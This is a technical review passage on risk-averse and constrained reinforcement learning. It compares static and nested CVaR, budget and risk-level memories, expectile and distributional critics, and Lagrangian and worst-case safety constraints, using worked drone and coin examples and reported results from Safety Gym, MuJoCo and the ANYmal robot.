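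Wang, Liang and colleagues tested their method only on a small problem built so that no policy without memory is optimal. Bisi tried several recent risk-neutral algorithms on harder tasks, including simulated trading and robot locomotion.

These reductions address the engineering objection better than the objection about data. The factor of 1/α remains in the general regret bound, and the agent now receives its reward only at the end of each run. Blindness to success can also recur. For the drone that crashes on a quarter of its flights, the best z for its current policy is −100. No flight scores below that, so every flight earns the same final reward and the agent learns nothing. If the engineer holds z at 10, a crash brings a penalty of 2,200 points and a successful delivery brings none, so the agent can learn to crash less often.

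## How risk-averse reinforcement learning works, and what experiments show

An engineer who accepts the need for extra data still has to decide when to apply the risk measure. Static risk applies it once, to the total return of a run. Nested risk, also called dynamic risk, applies it again at every step to what remains of the run. The two are equivalent for the mean, but for CVaR they can lead to different policies, and they need different algorithms.

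### One coin and two best plans

A coin pays the agent 0 or 10 points with equal probability. The agent then chooses between 4 points for certain and a fair gamble on 0 or 10. It faces this choice in the same state whichever way the coin fell. The designer scores the total by CVaR at 75%, the average over the worst three quarters of outcomes. There are four deterministic plans:

| Plan | Possible totals | Mean | CVaR at 75% |
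|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 4 (50%), 14 (50%) | 9 | 7.33 |
| Always gamble | 0 (25%), 10 (50%), 20 (25%) | 10 | 6.67 |
| Gamble after 0, safe after 10 | 0 (25%), 10 (25%), 14 (50%) | 9.5 | 8.00 |
| Safe after 0, gamble after 10 | 4 (50%), 10 (25%), 20 (25%) | 9.5 | 6.00 |

The best plan is to gamble after a 0 and play safe after a 10, because CVaR at 75% excludes the best quarter of outcomes. After a 10, winning the gamble raises the total to 20, which falls in the excluded quarter, while losing leaves it at 10 instead of the 14 from playing safe. After a 0, winning raises the total only to 10, which counts in full.

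Now suppose the coin has paid 0 and the designer applies the same measure to the rest of the game. The safe choice scores 4 and the gamble scores (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.75 = 3.33. She would now play safe, even though her plan already allowed for this result. An agent that decides again at this point plays safe after either result, which lowers its CVaR for the whole game from 8 to 7.33.

A measure that never produces such reversals is time-consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) defines this property for costs. For returns, it means that if two plans give the same reward now, and the first scores at least as high as the second in every situation that can follow, then the first must also score at least as high today. Static CVaR breaks this rule in the coin game. After a 0, "always safe" scores higher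 than the best plan, and after a 10 it scores the same, yet it scores lower before the coin falls.

Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a proof that any time-consistent measure, under a few mild conditions, must have the nested form

r₁ + ρ₁(r₂ + ρ₂(r₃ + …)),

where each ρ is a risk measure for a single step. The mean, the worst case and the undiscounted entropic measure can take this form and still be measures of the total return. CVaR cannot. In the coin game, nested CVaR gives the second choice a score of 4 and adds 3.33 for the coin, which makes 7.33. It gives the plan that static CVaR ranks first only 6.89. An agent that follows nested CVaR always plays safe and has no reason to change its mind on the way.

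The game also shows why a static CVaR agent needs memory. A policy that looks only at the current state cannot tell whether the coin gave 0 or 10, so it can only play safe every time, gamble every time, or choose at random. Playing safe is the best of these and scores 7.33. To reach 8, the agent has to remember the coin's result.

Some operators may dislike how the agent uses this memory. Suppose the drone loses 200 points to a battery fault on 4.5% of days. At a CVaR level of 5%, all of these days are already among the worst, so after a fault the drone can raise the day's CVaR only by raising its average return from then on. It therefore flies route B, the one with the crashes, after a fault, and route A on ordinary days. This is correct if the operator wants her worst days to be less bad on average, but it is the opposite of what she wants if she sees a fault as a reason to take more care.

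### What nested risk adds up

Suppose the drone flies route B 100 times in a row, with one flight per step, no discounting, and a new drone after each crash. Under nested CVaR at 5%, each flight scores −10.4 and the series scores −1,040, the average result when 20 of the 100 flights crash. Static CVaR at 5% is the average result over the worst 5% of whole series, which contain 3.4 crashes on average, and it comes to about 814. Route A scores 1,000 under both.

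In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) prefer static risk because, they write, nested policies are harder to interpret and often too conservative. For the drone, however, there is an argument for the nested score. Over 10,000 flights, static CVaR ranks B above A, as shown earlier. Nested CVaR still ranks A first because it scores one flight at a time, as a person under the flight path might.

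The nested score also depends on how finely the engineer divides time, which is harder to defend. Suppose wind adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to a flight's return. CVaR at 5%, applied once to the whole flight, subtracts 2.06 points for this noise. If the controller acts 100 times per flight and each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total noise is the same, but nested CVaR subtracts 0.206 points at every step, or 20.6 in all. An engineer who speeds up the control loop therefore makes the agent more cautious without changing α, and a value of α that suits one machine may be useless on another.

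### Remembering a budget

The standard method for static CVaR goes back to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011. It relies on the formula for CVaR as a maximum over a threshold z, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced. The designer wants the maximum over policies too, and may take the two maxima in either order:

max over z of { z − (1/α) × min over policies of E[max(z − G, 0)] }.

For a fixed z, the agent only has to minimize the expected amount by which its return falls short of z. Its state includes a budget b, as in the earlier reductions to risk-neutral problems, which starts at z and shrinks as rewards arrive.

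In the coin game the best z is 14. After a 0 the budget is still 14, and gambling is better because its expected shortfall is 9, compared with 10 for the safe choice. After a 10 the budget is 4, and the safe choice is better because it leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves 2 on average. The agent needs only one rule for both cases: gamble when the budget is above 8 and play safe when it is below.

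With discounting, the budget b becomes (b − r)/γ after a reward r. Dividing by γ accounts for later rewards counting for less. If γ is 0.99 and the agent receives no reward for 100 steps, a budget of 14 grows to about 38, because making up the same shortfall would now take about 38 points.

Muni and colleagues identify two practical faults in the original method. The agent learns how well it did only from the final shortfall, even if the environment gives informative rewards at every step. And in an endless discounted run there is no final step, so the Bellman equation contains no reward at all:

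V(s, b) = γ × max over a of E[V(s′, b′)].

The only bounded solution to this equation is a table full of zeros, so a program that starts from zeros, as many do, never learns anything. Bäuerle and Ott's proof of convergence holds only if the program starts from a function in a special class of unbounded functions, and it isn't clear how to keep a neural network inside that class.

The remedy of Muni and colleagues is to pay the agent at every step for the part of the budget that it fills:

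training reward = max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0).

In the coin game with z = 14, the coin's 10 points earn a training reward of 10 and leave a budget of 4. Taking the safe 4 points then earns a reward of 4. Winning the gamble also earns only 4, because the other 6 points exceed the budget, and losing earns nothing. The rewards over a run add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one, so the best policy is the same as before. The new equation's only bounded solution is the correct one, and repeated passes converge to it from any bounded starting point.

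A program still has to store values for a continuous range of budgets, so Muni and colleagues use a grid and round each new budget to a grid point. If no reward is positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant, this rounding can give upper and lower bounds on the best achievable CVaR, which are more useful to a safety engineer than a single estimate. Rounding in one direction gives the upper bound. Rounding in the other gives the lower bound, and the policy computed that way is guaranteed to reach that lower bound in the model.

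The guarantee is loose, however. With grid spacing Δ, the policy's CVaR may fall short of the best by up to γΔ/((1 − γ)α). For γ = 0.99 and α = 5%, keeping this bound to one point requires a spacing of about 0.0005. If rewards range up to 10 points per step, the grid then needs about four million budgets for each state.

In their experiment, a coarser grid of 5,000 budgets per state was enough. A simulated robot crosses a small map with craters, losing 1 point per step and 10 points for entering a crater, and it sometimes moves in an unintended direction. The team trained ten agents and ran each policy 10,000 times at CVaR levels from 1% to 100%. At low levels, the risk-averse policies had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral one and entered fewer craters. The agent switched to a longer, safer route at a level between 50% and 60%. The Q-learning version was less reliable near this switch,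 where the two routes score almost the same.

After the agent sees a transition and its reward, the program can compute what would have followed from every other budget and update them all, so learning about thousands of budgets does not require thousands of times as much experience. A different α only changes the starting budget, so one training run covers every risk level. This result is for tabular learning, and the team did not test neural networks.

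Ávila Pires and colleagues combined a similar memory, which they call stock, with a neural network based on QR-DQN. A single trained agent could finish games of Pong with different scores, depending on the stock it started with. This suggests that a network can learn to use the running total, although reaching a chosen score in Pong doesn't test how an agent handles rare disasters.

### Remembering a risk level

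Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed a different memory in 2015. They started from the dual form of CVaR, the lowest mean under altered probabilities. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, set out how this works step by step. For a return G that begins after the next transition,

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) × CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(G from s′).

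The factor ξ(s′) raises or lowers the weight of next state s′. It also changes the risk level there, from α to αξ(s′).

Under the best plan in the coin game, the coin pays 0 in two thirds of the worst three quarters of outcomes, compared with half of all outcomes. The ratio of these shares is 4/3, so after a 0 the level rises from 75% to 100%. The agent is then risk-neutral and gambles for an average of 5. After a 10, the ratio is 2/3, so the level falls to 50% and the agent takes the safe 4, for a total of 14. The score is ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 14 = 8, the correct value.

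A risk level is easier to store than a budget because it always lies between 0 and 1. Chow and colleagues turned the formula into an algorithm by letting the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level. Godbout and Durand cite half a dozen later papers that built on it. In 2023, however, Hau and colleagues published examples in which the algorithm returns the wrong policy.

A small change to the coin game shows how the error arises. Half of all runs now end immediately with 9 points, and the rest reach the choice between a safe 4 and the gamble on 0 or 10. The designer uses CVaR at 50%, which is the average of the worst half of runs. If the agent plays safe, those runs all return 4. If it gambles, they are an equal mix of zeros and nines, so the average is 4.5. No plan does better than 4.5, but the algorithm calculates a value of 4.83.

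The cause is the order in which the agent and an imagined opponent move. The opponent chooses the weights to make the score as low as possible. A real agent commits to an action before the opponent chooses, but in the algorithm the agent sees the weights first, because they determine the risk level. If the opponent puts all the weight on the case where the agent has a choice, the risk level there is 100% and the agent gambles for an average of 5. The opponent does best with a weight of five sixths, where the gamble and the safe choice both score 4 and the total is ⅚ × 4 + ⅙ × 9 = 4.83.

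Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value of a policy is never below its true static CVaR, so any error is optimistic, which is a problem for a safety case. They also prove that the two values are equal for policies that depend only on the current state. An engineer can therefore still use the decomposition to evaluate a policy of this kind that someone else has trained.

A better search would not fix the method. In one of Hau and colleagues' examples, agents that start at levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a level of 50%, but the best action there is different for each, so no single policy based on the state and the level can choose correctly for all three. Godbout and Durand conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each starting level. That advice does not apply to budgets, because Muni and colleagues' table covers all levels at once.

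### Policy gradients for CVaR

Policy-gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation. For CVaR, the direction in which they adjust the policy is

(1/α) × E[(G − q) × 1{G ≤ q} × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here q is the value at risk, 1{G ≤ q} is 1 for runs in the tail and 0 for the others, and the sum is over the actions taken in a run. Each run that returned less than q makes its actions less likely.

These methods waste data and can suffer from blindness to success, as the maze experiment of Greenberg and colleagues showed. Muni and colleagues add that most of them search only among policies without memory. In the coin game, such a method settles on playing safe every time, because a policy that gambles with probability p has a CVaR of 7.33 − 0.67p, so every update lowers p. Giving the policy the reward collected so far as an extra input lets it follow the plan worth 8 and adds almost no computation.

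### Learning with nested risk

Nested risk needs no memory, because it has a Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = ρ(r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

Learning from samples is difficult because a single transition gives an unbiased estimate of a mean but not of CVaR. Luo and Delage (2026) address this in two ways in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*.

One is to replace CVaR with the expectile, a coherent measure that a program can learn about as easily as the mean. The α-expectile is the number y for which

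(1 − α) × E[max(y − X, 0)] = α × E[max(X − y, 0)].

At α = 50%, the expectile is the mean. At 5%, route B has an expectile of about −6 and route A has one of 10. The learning rule is Q-learning, except that it multiplies negative prediction errors by 1 − α and positive ones by α. At 5%, a negative error therefore moves the estimate 19 times as far as a positive error of the same size.

To estimate CVaR, the program learns a quantile and a CVaR value for each state and action. The quantile estimate updates quickly, and the CVaR estimate, which is calculated from it, updates more slowly. The policy has to change more slowly still, so the engineer must tune three learning speeds that depend on one another.

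Improving the policy is also harder than in the risk-neutral case. Computing the exact gradient requires runs from an altered environment in which bad transitions happen more often. Luo and Delage instead use ordinary experience and raise the probability of actions with a better risk-adjusted value. They prove that this method finds the best policy in finite problems if the values are accurate.

Ruszczyński and Zhang change the risk measure to make it easier to estimate. Their program draws N possible next states, keeps the value of the worst one, and learns the average of these worst values. With N = 2, route B scores 0.9801 × 12 − 0.0199 × 100 = 9.77, just below route A's 10, so even with this mild measure the program chooses route A and avoids the risk of a crash. The method requires a simulator that can draw several next states from the same situation. Their bound on regret contains the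 factor N^(H−1) for a run of H steps. With N = 2 and H = 20, this factor is about 520,000, so the bound is of little use except in short problems.

Luo and Delage tested their two algorithms in four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In two small grid tasks, a maze and a walk along a cliff, both algorithms found the cautious path. The other two tasks needed neural networks. In one of these, a lunar-landing game, the right half of the screen added zero-mean random noise to every step's reward, so a risk-averse agent should stay on the left. The expectile agent stayed there more often than a risk-neutral agent, and its returns had a higher CVaR at 20%. The nested CVaR agent also kept to the left, but performed slightly worse overall than the risk-neutral agent.

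The settings in that game show how quickly nested risk accumulates. For the CVaR agent, the team tried levels of 50%, 70% and 90% and chose 90%. Even at that level, which sounds almost risk-neutral, each noisy step lowers the agent's score by about half a point, and an episode can last 500 steps. Both algorithms did worse when α was too small, perhaps because a very cautious agent explores too little. The tail figures are rough, since each is the average of the three worst of 15 episodes.

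### Distributional critics that rank actions by risk

The simplest method to program is a standard distributional algorithm with a different rule for choosing actions. The agent learns the distribution of the remaining return for each action, then takes the action with the highest CVaR instead of the highest mean. In 2022 Lim and Malik showed that the resulting policy is sometimes optimal for neither static nor nested risk. Muni and colleagues, Luo and Delage, and Moghimi and Ku all cite this finding.

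The earlier example, in which a day may bring an easy job or a delivery, shows the failure for static risk. The agent flies route A on delivery days, although flying route B would give the whole day a higher CVaR.

A choice between a sure 500 points and a contract for 100 flights on route B, again with CVaR at 5%, shows the failure for nested risk. The agent accepts the contract because the learned distribution of its total has a CVaR of about 814. Nested CVaR values the contract at −1,040, so an agent optimizing it would refuse. At each decision, the learned agent applies its measure to the whole remaining return. It therefore ignores past rewards, as nested risk does, but lets good and bad future outcomes offset each other, as static risk does.

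Because of this defect, the level α no longer describes any property of the finished policy, though the agent may still behave well. An engineer who sets α to 5% cannot tell a regulator that the agent has the best possible average over the worst 5% of flights.

### Static risk in an actor-critic

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses a distributional critic to optimize static risk. The method covers CVaR and weighted averages of CVaR at several levels, including mixtures with the mean. It alternates between computing the threshold z from the learned distribution of returns from the starting state and training the policy for that threshold, with the reward so far and the current discount added to the state. For mixtures, a curve made of several thresholds replaces the single z.

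Reading off the threshold takes less computation than searching for it, but the agent can get stuck on a plan that isn't the best. An agent that begins the coin game by playing safe every time has a 75% quantile of 14, which is the best threshold, and finds the best plan in one round. An agent that begins by gambling every time has a quantile of 10. With that threshold, points above a total of 10 do not count, so after the coin pays 10 the agent has no reason to stop gambling, and its score can stay at 6.67. Moghimi and Ku prove that the score never falls from one round to the next and that the procedure converges, but not that it finds the best policy.

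They tested the method in simulated trading, HIV treatment and robot locomotion. The table compares several of their agents with the risk-neutral versions of the same algorithms. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert one gets 100. "Offline" agents learned from a fixed dataset.

| Task and algorithm | Risk-neutral: mean / CVaR | Risk-averse: mean / CVaR |
|---|---|---|
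| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 82.2 / 76.4 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
| Walker2D, TD3 | 82.3 / 67.0 | 97.2 / 93.6 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 100.1 / 95.3 | 101.2 / 99.1 |
| Hopper, actor-critic | 105.2 / 104.6 | 98.7 / 96.8 |
| HIV treatment, offline TD3 | 71.8 / 37.3 | 76.0 / 43.7 |
| Share portfolio, offline TD3 | 100.0 / 0.8 | 87.4 / 33.2 |
| Hopper, offline TD3 | 68.3 / 56.6 | 54.2 / 43.4 |

The CVaR level is 10% for HIV treatment and 20% elsewhere. The portfolio agent maximised CVaR alone, and the others maximised a mixture of CVaR and the mean.

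HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Hopper are simulated walking machines to which the team added random penalties. In HalfCheetah, each step above a set speed has a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty. In four of the seven rows, the risk-averse agent had a higher mean as well as a better tail. No policy has a higher mean than the one that maximises the mean, so the risk-neutral agents must have stopped short of their own optimum. The risk-averse objective therefore seems to have made training easier on these tasks. The penalties may have helped, since they average 7 points for each step above the set speed, which gives even a risk-neutral agent a reason to slow down.

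The expected trade-off appeared only in the portfolio experiment, where the agent's mean score fell by 12.6 points and its CVaR rose by 32.4 on market data not seen in training. But the CVaR varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 40.6. With a mixture that put 20% of the weight on the mean, the mean score fell slightly more, by 15.4 points, and CVaR rose almost as much, but its standard deviation was only 15.9.

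On Hopper with a fixed dataset, the risk-averse agent did worse on both measures, and IQL, a risk-neutral competitor, beat it with scores of 78.0 and 67.3. Moghimi and Ku suggest that estimates of the lowest quantiles are noisy because they rest on few samples. Their agent still beat the two other risk-sensitive methods in the comparison, whose means were 36.5 and 37.7, so the result should only lower an engineer's expectations of how far the method will beat a good risk-neutral baseline.

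On Hopper, DSAC, an agent whose critic ranks actions by risk, scored a mean of 54.4, against 101.2 for the static version of TD3. But DSAC scored only 62.2 without any risk measure, so most of the gap comes from the underlying algorithm. A fairer test, on a trading task, compared two versions of TD3 with the same risk measure, one static and one that ranked actions by risk at every step. The second was more conservative and earned a lower mean at the more cautious settings.

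### A walking robot with a risk setting

The experiments described so far used only simulation. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) also tested their method on a physical robot, the four-legged ANYmal. They wanted an operator to be able to make the robot bolder or more cautious while it walks, without training a new policy.

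One method for legged robots modifies PPO, the algorithm usually used to train them. The critic learns quantiles of the return, and the program takes a weighted average that gives the bad ones more weight. The policy receives the risk setting β as an input, along with joint measurements, a map of the ground and the commanded velocity. The program draws β at random during training, so one network learns behaviour for the whole range of risk settings.

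Their main risk measure, the Wang measure, replaces a cumulative probability τ with Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At β = 0, the measure equals the mean. For route B, β = 1 raises the weight of a crash from 1% to 9.2% and gives a score of 1.7. At β = 1.5, the most cautious setting in training, the weight is 20% and the score is −10.9, close to CVaR at 5%. Negative values of β make the robot risk-seeking.

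The team steered a simulated robot round an obstacle course with steep stairs, a 55 cm barrier and a pit 85 cm deep. At a cautious setting, the robot walked slowly, descended the stairs safely on every attempt, and did not climb the barrier or enter the pit when steered towards them. At a risk-seeking setting, it always tried to follow the steering commands. It usually got over the barrier, but fell on most attempts at the stairs and often crashed in the pit.

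In a separate test, the team trained ten policies with each of three algorithms. The average return was 27.62 for the new algorithm, 27.86 for ordinary PPO and 21.1 for DSAC. The new algorithm's policies were all trained to maximise the mean return in this test, so the small gap between it and PPO comes from learning a distribution rather than from risk aversion. The comparison was fair to PPO because earlier researchers had tuned its settings extensively for this task. The new algorithm reused those settings without further tuning.

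To test the risk setting itself, Schneider and colleagues compared their algorithm with two versions of PPO that adjusted the reward instead. One multiplied the reward for following the commanded velocity by a factor between 0 and 2. The other applied the Wang measure to the separate terms of the reward, and could learn only with settings in a narrow range, from −0.25 to 0.25. The team lacked the computing power to train each method more than once, so an engineer cannot tell a better algorithm from a lucky run. The simulator was also deterministic in this test, so results varied with the terrain and the robot's starting direction but not with chance events such as a slipping foot.

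The paper presents the method as a way to avoid further tuning of the reward, but it also adds a reward for staying upright and makes the collision penalty depend on the force of impact. Part of the robot's caution may come from these changes.

The team had the physical ANYmal climb steps of different heights. When commanded to climb a large step, the robot did not attempt it at a cautious setting but did at a risk-seeking one. The team claims only that the risk setting changed the hardware's behaviour, not that it reduced falls. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik's criticism applies to this method too, so changing β makes the robot bolder or more cautious, but a given value does not correspond to a known level of tail risk. An operator could still find β useful, provided that the robot is safe when it does not move.

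## Safety as a constraint on expected cost

Risk-averse methods change what the agent maximises, but many designers instead keep the mean return as the objective and put a separate limit on harm. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) describes a limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning. It argues that a designer who penalises harm in the reward has to balance safety against performance by hand, whereas with a limit the algorithm finds the balance.

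### The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a second signal, a cost c(s, a) that is never negative, and a limit d. Write C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … for the total cost of a run. The problem is then to

maximise E[G] over all policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Suppose the drone's reward of −100 for a crash covers only the aircraft. To protect people on the ground, the operator adds a cost of 1 per crash and sets the limit d = 0.002, or one crash in 500 flights. If the drone flies route B with probability q, its expected return is 10 + 0.88q and its expected cost is 0.01q. The best policy within the limit has q = 0.2, so the drone randomly chooses route B for one flight in five on average, and its expected return is 10.176. Constrained agents often need to choose at random like this, which a risk-neutral agent without a limit never needs to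 do.

### The Lagrangian method

The standard algorithm combines return and cost into one score, using a multiplier κ ≥ 0:

E[G] − κ(E[C] − d).

The agent tries to raise this score, while κ moves to lower it. If the policy exceeds the limit, a larger κ lowers the score without end. If the policy is within the limit, the lowest score occurs at κ = 0 and equals the ordinary return. The policy with the best score under the least favourable κ is therefore the best policy within the limit. In practice, the program repeats three steps:

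1. It collects a batch of runs with the current policy and measures their average cost.
2. It changes κ by a small step size times (average cost − d), but never lets κ fall below zero. The multiplier thus rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare.
3. It treats r − κc as the reward and improves the policy with an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm.

In the drone example, the score changes with q at a rate of 0.88 − 0.01κ. When κ is below 88, the agent prefers route B and exceeds the limit, so κ rises. When κ is above 88, the agent prefers route A and has no crashes, so κ falls. At 88, the total penalty for a crash is 188 and the two routes tie. The operator no longer has to work out this penalty from the crash rate and the payments. If an urgent parcel raises the payment on route B from 12 to 30, κ rises to 1,870 and the limit on crashes stays the same.

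However, at κ = 88 the agent is indifferent between the routes, so nothing keeps q at 0.2. An agent that adapts quickly will alternate between periods of flying only A and only B. The multiplier rises four times as fast on B as it falls on A, so the drone spends a fifth of its training on B and its average crash rate over training meets the limit. But if the engineer stops training during a period on B, the policy she deploys will crash five times as often as the limit allows. One remedy is to adjust κ with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, which also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing.

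### The limit is itself an average

A limit on expected cost is risk-neutral about cost. A policy whose cost is 0 in 99% of runs and 100 in the other 1% has an expected cost of 1, so it meets the limit "expected cost at most 1". Yet its average cost over the worst 5% of runs is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 20. The table compares this policy with one whose cost is exactly 1 in every run.

| Constraint | Cost 100 in 1% of runs | Cost 1 in every run |
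|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | met (1) | met (1) |
| Chance constraint: cost above 1 in at most 5% of runs | met (1%) | met (0%) |
| CVaR of cost at 5% at most 1 | broken (20) | met (1) |
| No cost at any step | broken | broken |

A chance constraint, like VaR, does not account for how severe the bad runs are, but lowering the permitted share of bad runs from 5% to 0.5% would exclude the first policy, which has 1%. To meet the CVaR constraint, that policy's share would have to fall to 0.05%.

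A limit on the cost of each step is the strictest of these constraints if the limit is zero. A positive limit may be lenient. For example, a limit of 1 per step permits a total cost of 100 over a run of 100 steps.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (*SB-TRPO*, 2025) argue that a positive limit on expected cost suits gradual costs such as wear or battery use, but not collisions, where no amount is acceptable. They require the probability of ever incurring a cost to be zero. Since costs are never negative, this is the same as requiring an expected cost of zero, so when the limit d is 0, constraining the mean is equivalent to constraining CVaR.

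A limit of zero on expected cost may be impossible to meet, because even a careful flight has some chance of a crash. The method of Wagner and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in one small step. The agent can use the remaining freedom to improve its return. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest achievable cost and, if the fraction is below 1, the best return at that cost. The version they can run in practice has only a local guarantee.

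### A preference that no single reward can express

Bowling and colleagues use constrained problems to test the reward hypothesis. In their example, an agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice. It should maximise the mean of one reward, r₁, while keeping the mean of another, r₂, at zero or above.

| History | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

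Let X be an even chance of RL or RR, and let Y be LL for certain. The designer prefers X because its mean r₂ of 0 is allowed and Y's mean r₂ of −1 is not. Mixing each with an equal chance of RR reverses the preference. The mixture with X has a mean r₁ of 0.25 and a mean r₂ of 0.5, while the mixture with Y has a mean r₁ of 0.5 and a mean r₂ of 0. Both mixtures are allowed, so the designer prefers the one with Y for its higher mean r₁. This reversal violates the independence axiom, which every ranking by the average of a single reward satisfies.

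The same thing happens to the drone. On a delivery day, always flying route B breaks the limit of 0.002 crashes. But if 95% of days bring an easy job with no risk of a crash, flying B on the other days has an expected cost of 0.0005 crashes, which is within the limit, and it earns more reward than flying A. The Lagrange multiplier is 88 in the first case and 0 in the second. The Lagrangian method turns each constrained problem into one with a single reward, but that reward differs between problems.

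Bowling and colleagues also say that constraints violate continuity, although their example contains a slip. They treat RR as forbidden, but RR is the only history with a positive r₂. Replacing RR with LR fixes the example. For the drone, violating continuity means that a plan with a crash rate just above the limit ranks below every permitted plan, however much more it would earn.

Whether the reversal counts against constraints or against the axiom depends on the limit's purpose. If the operator set the limit because a falling drone could kill someone, the reversal counts against the constraint because, as with CVaR, a job that never came in does not reduce the risk to people under the flight path.

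A limit can also be a shared allowance, such as a battery charge or a regulator's cap on a fleet's total crashes. What one flight may use then depends on what the others use, so the reversal is an intended result of the rule. It doesn't count against the axiom either, because the axiom concerns what people ultimately value, and a cap controls a total without requiring anyone to know what each delivery is worth.

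An operator can avoid the reversal by applying the limit from every state. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint this way, requiring the expected remaining cost to stay within d wherever the agent starts. Always flying B then breaks the limit at the depot with the delivery in hand, regardless of what else could have happened that morning.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) shows how often a policy can exceed its cost limit while meeting it on average. In its example, an agent has two steps. On each step it can move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, which brings neither. The cost limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 on each step has an expected cost of 1.8, but its cost is 2 in 81% of runs. Those runs exceed the limit by only 0.05, so the example illustrates frequent violations rather than severe ones.

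Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic is a Lagrangian method that replaces the mean cost with CVaR. A critic learns the mean and variance of future cost and treats the distribution as normal, so CVaR equals the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 0.20 at a level of 90%, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%.

The normal approximation can fail badly for rare disasters. For the policy that costs 100 in 1% of runs, it gives a CVaR of 21.5 at the 5% level, close to the true 20. At the 1% level it gives 27.5, but the true figure is 100.

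Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A robot had to reach a goal and incurred a cost of 1 for every step in a hazardous area, with a limit of 15 per run. They trained each algorithm three times in a setting with fixed hazards and in another that rearranged them for every run. The table gives results from 300 test runs per algorithm in the setting with fixed hazards.

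| Algorithm | Mean cost | Mean cost, worst 10% of runs | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO, limit on the mean | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC at 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC at 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC at 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on average, but its worst runs were far worse than the unconstrained agent's. Almost all its cost came from the worst tenth of runs, and the average cost of the rest was about 0.1. This closely resembles the invented policy that costs 0 in 99% of runs. Based on these figures, at most about 11% of SAC-Lagrangian's runs can have exceeded the limit. Yang and colleagues report that WCSAC at 90% exceeded it about as often but had far fewer extreme costs, and that the more cautious settings exceeded it less often.

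Only WCSAC at 10% brought the average of the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the trained agents. At 90% and 50%, the algorithm stayed well below its own limits, so it gave up more return than the constraint required. The numbers are also uncertain. In the tasks of Tomilin and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean after three training runs and ±22% after five.

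*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that WCSAC limits an average of CVaRs rather than the CVaR of a run's total cost. Suppose 1% of starting positions lead to a cost of 100 for certain and the rest lead to none. The CVaR from each position is 100 or 0, and the average of these is 1, but the 5% CVaR of the total cost is 20. The paper's algorithm, SDAC, limits the CVaR of the total. With the CVaR level set to 25%, it met the constraint in all four Safety Gym tasks and had, on average, 1.78 times fewer violations than the next best method.

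### Pessimistic agents in Safety Gym

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues) applies risk aversion to the return instead of the cost. Its algorithm ranks the 30 runs in a batch by total reward and gives the poor ones more weight in the policy update. The weights come from the Wang measure, also used for the ANYmal robot, with its parameter set to 0.5. For route B, this setting raises the weight of a crash from 1% to 3.4%, enough to rank route A higher.

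The experiments used six obstacle-filled tasks, in which one of two robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, and each agent was trained five times. The first set of experiments had no cost limit, only a small fixed penalty for each unsafe event. In five tasks, the pessimistic agents earned more total reward at lower cost than the risk-neutral algorithms PPO and TRPO, and a less pessimistic setting did the same in the sixth.

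The longer preprint, *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022), gives test returns for three of the tasks. Each agent completed 1,000 test runs per training run.

| Task | Mean return, trained on the mean | Mean return, trained pessimistically |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Car robot, buttons | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Point robot, pushing | 4.1 | 9.3 |

As in several of Moghimi and Ku's experiments, the risk-neutral agents achieved a lower mean than they could have. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that pessimistic weights help the agent explore by keeping its policy more random for longer, and that they also direct learning to situations the agent still handles badly.

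In the second set, a multiplier enforced a limit equal to half the cost of an agent trained without a penalty. In all six tasks, the pessimistic agents earned more reward than the other constrained methods at the same average cost. But the limit applied to expected cost, so these results do not show that severe runs became rarer. The preprint also reports that two standard Lagrangian methods oscillated unless the multiplier changed very slowly or the limit was very low, and that CPO exceeded its limits.

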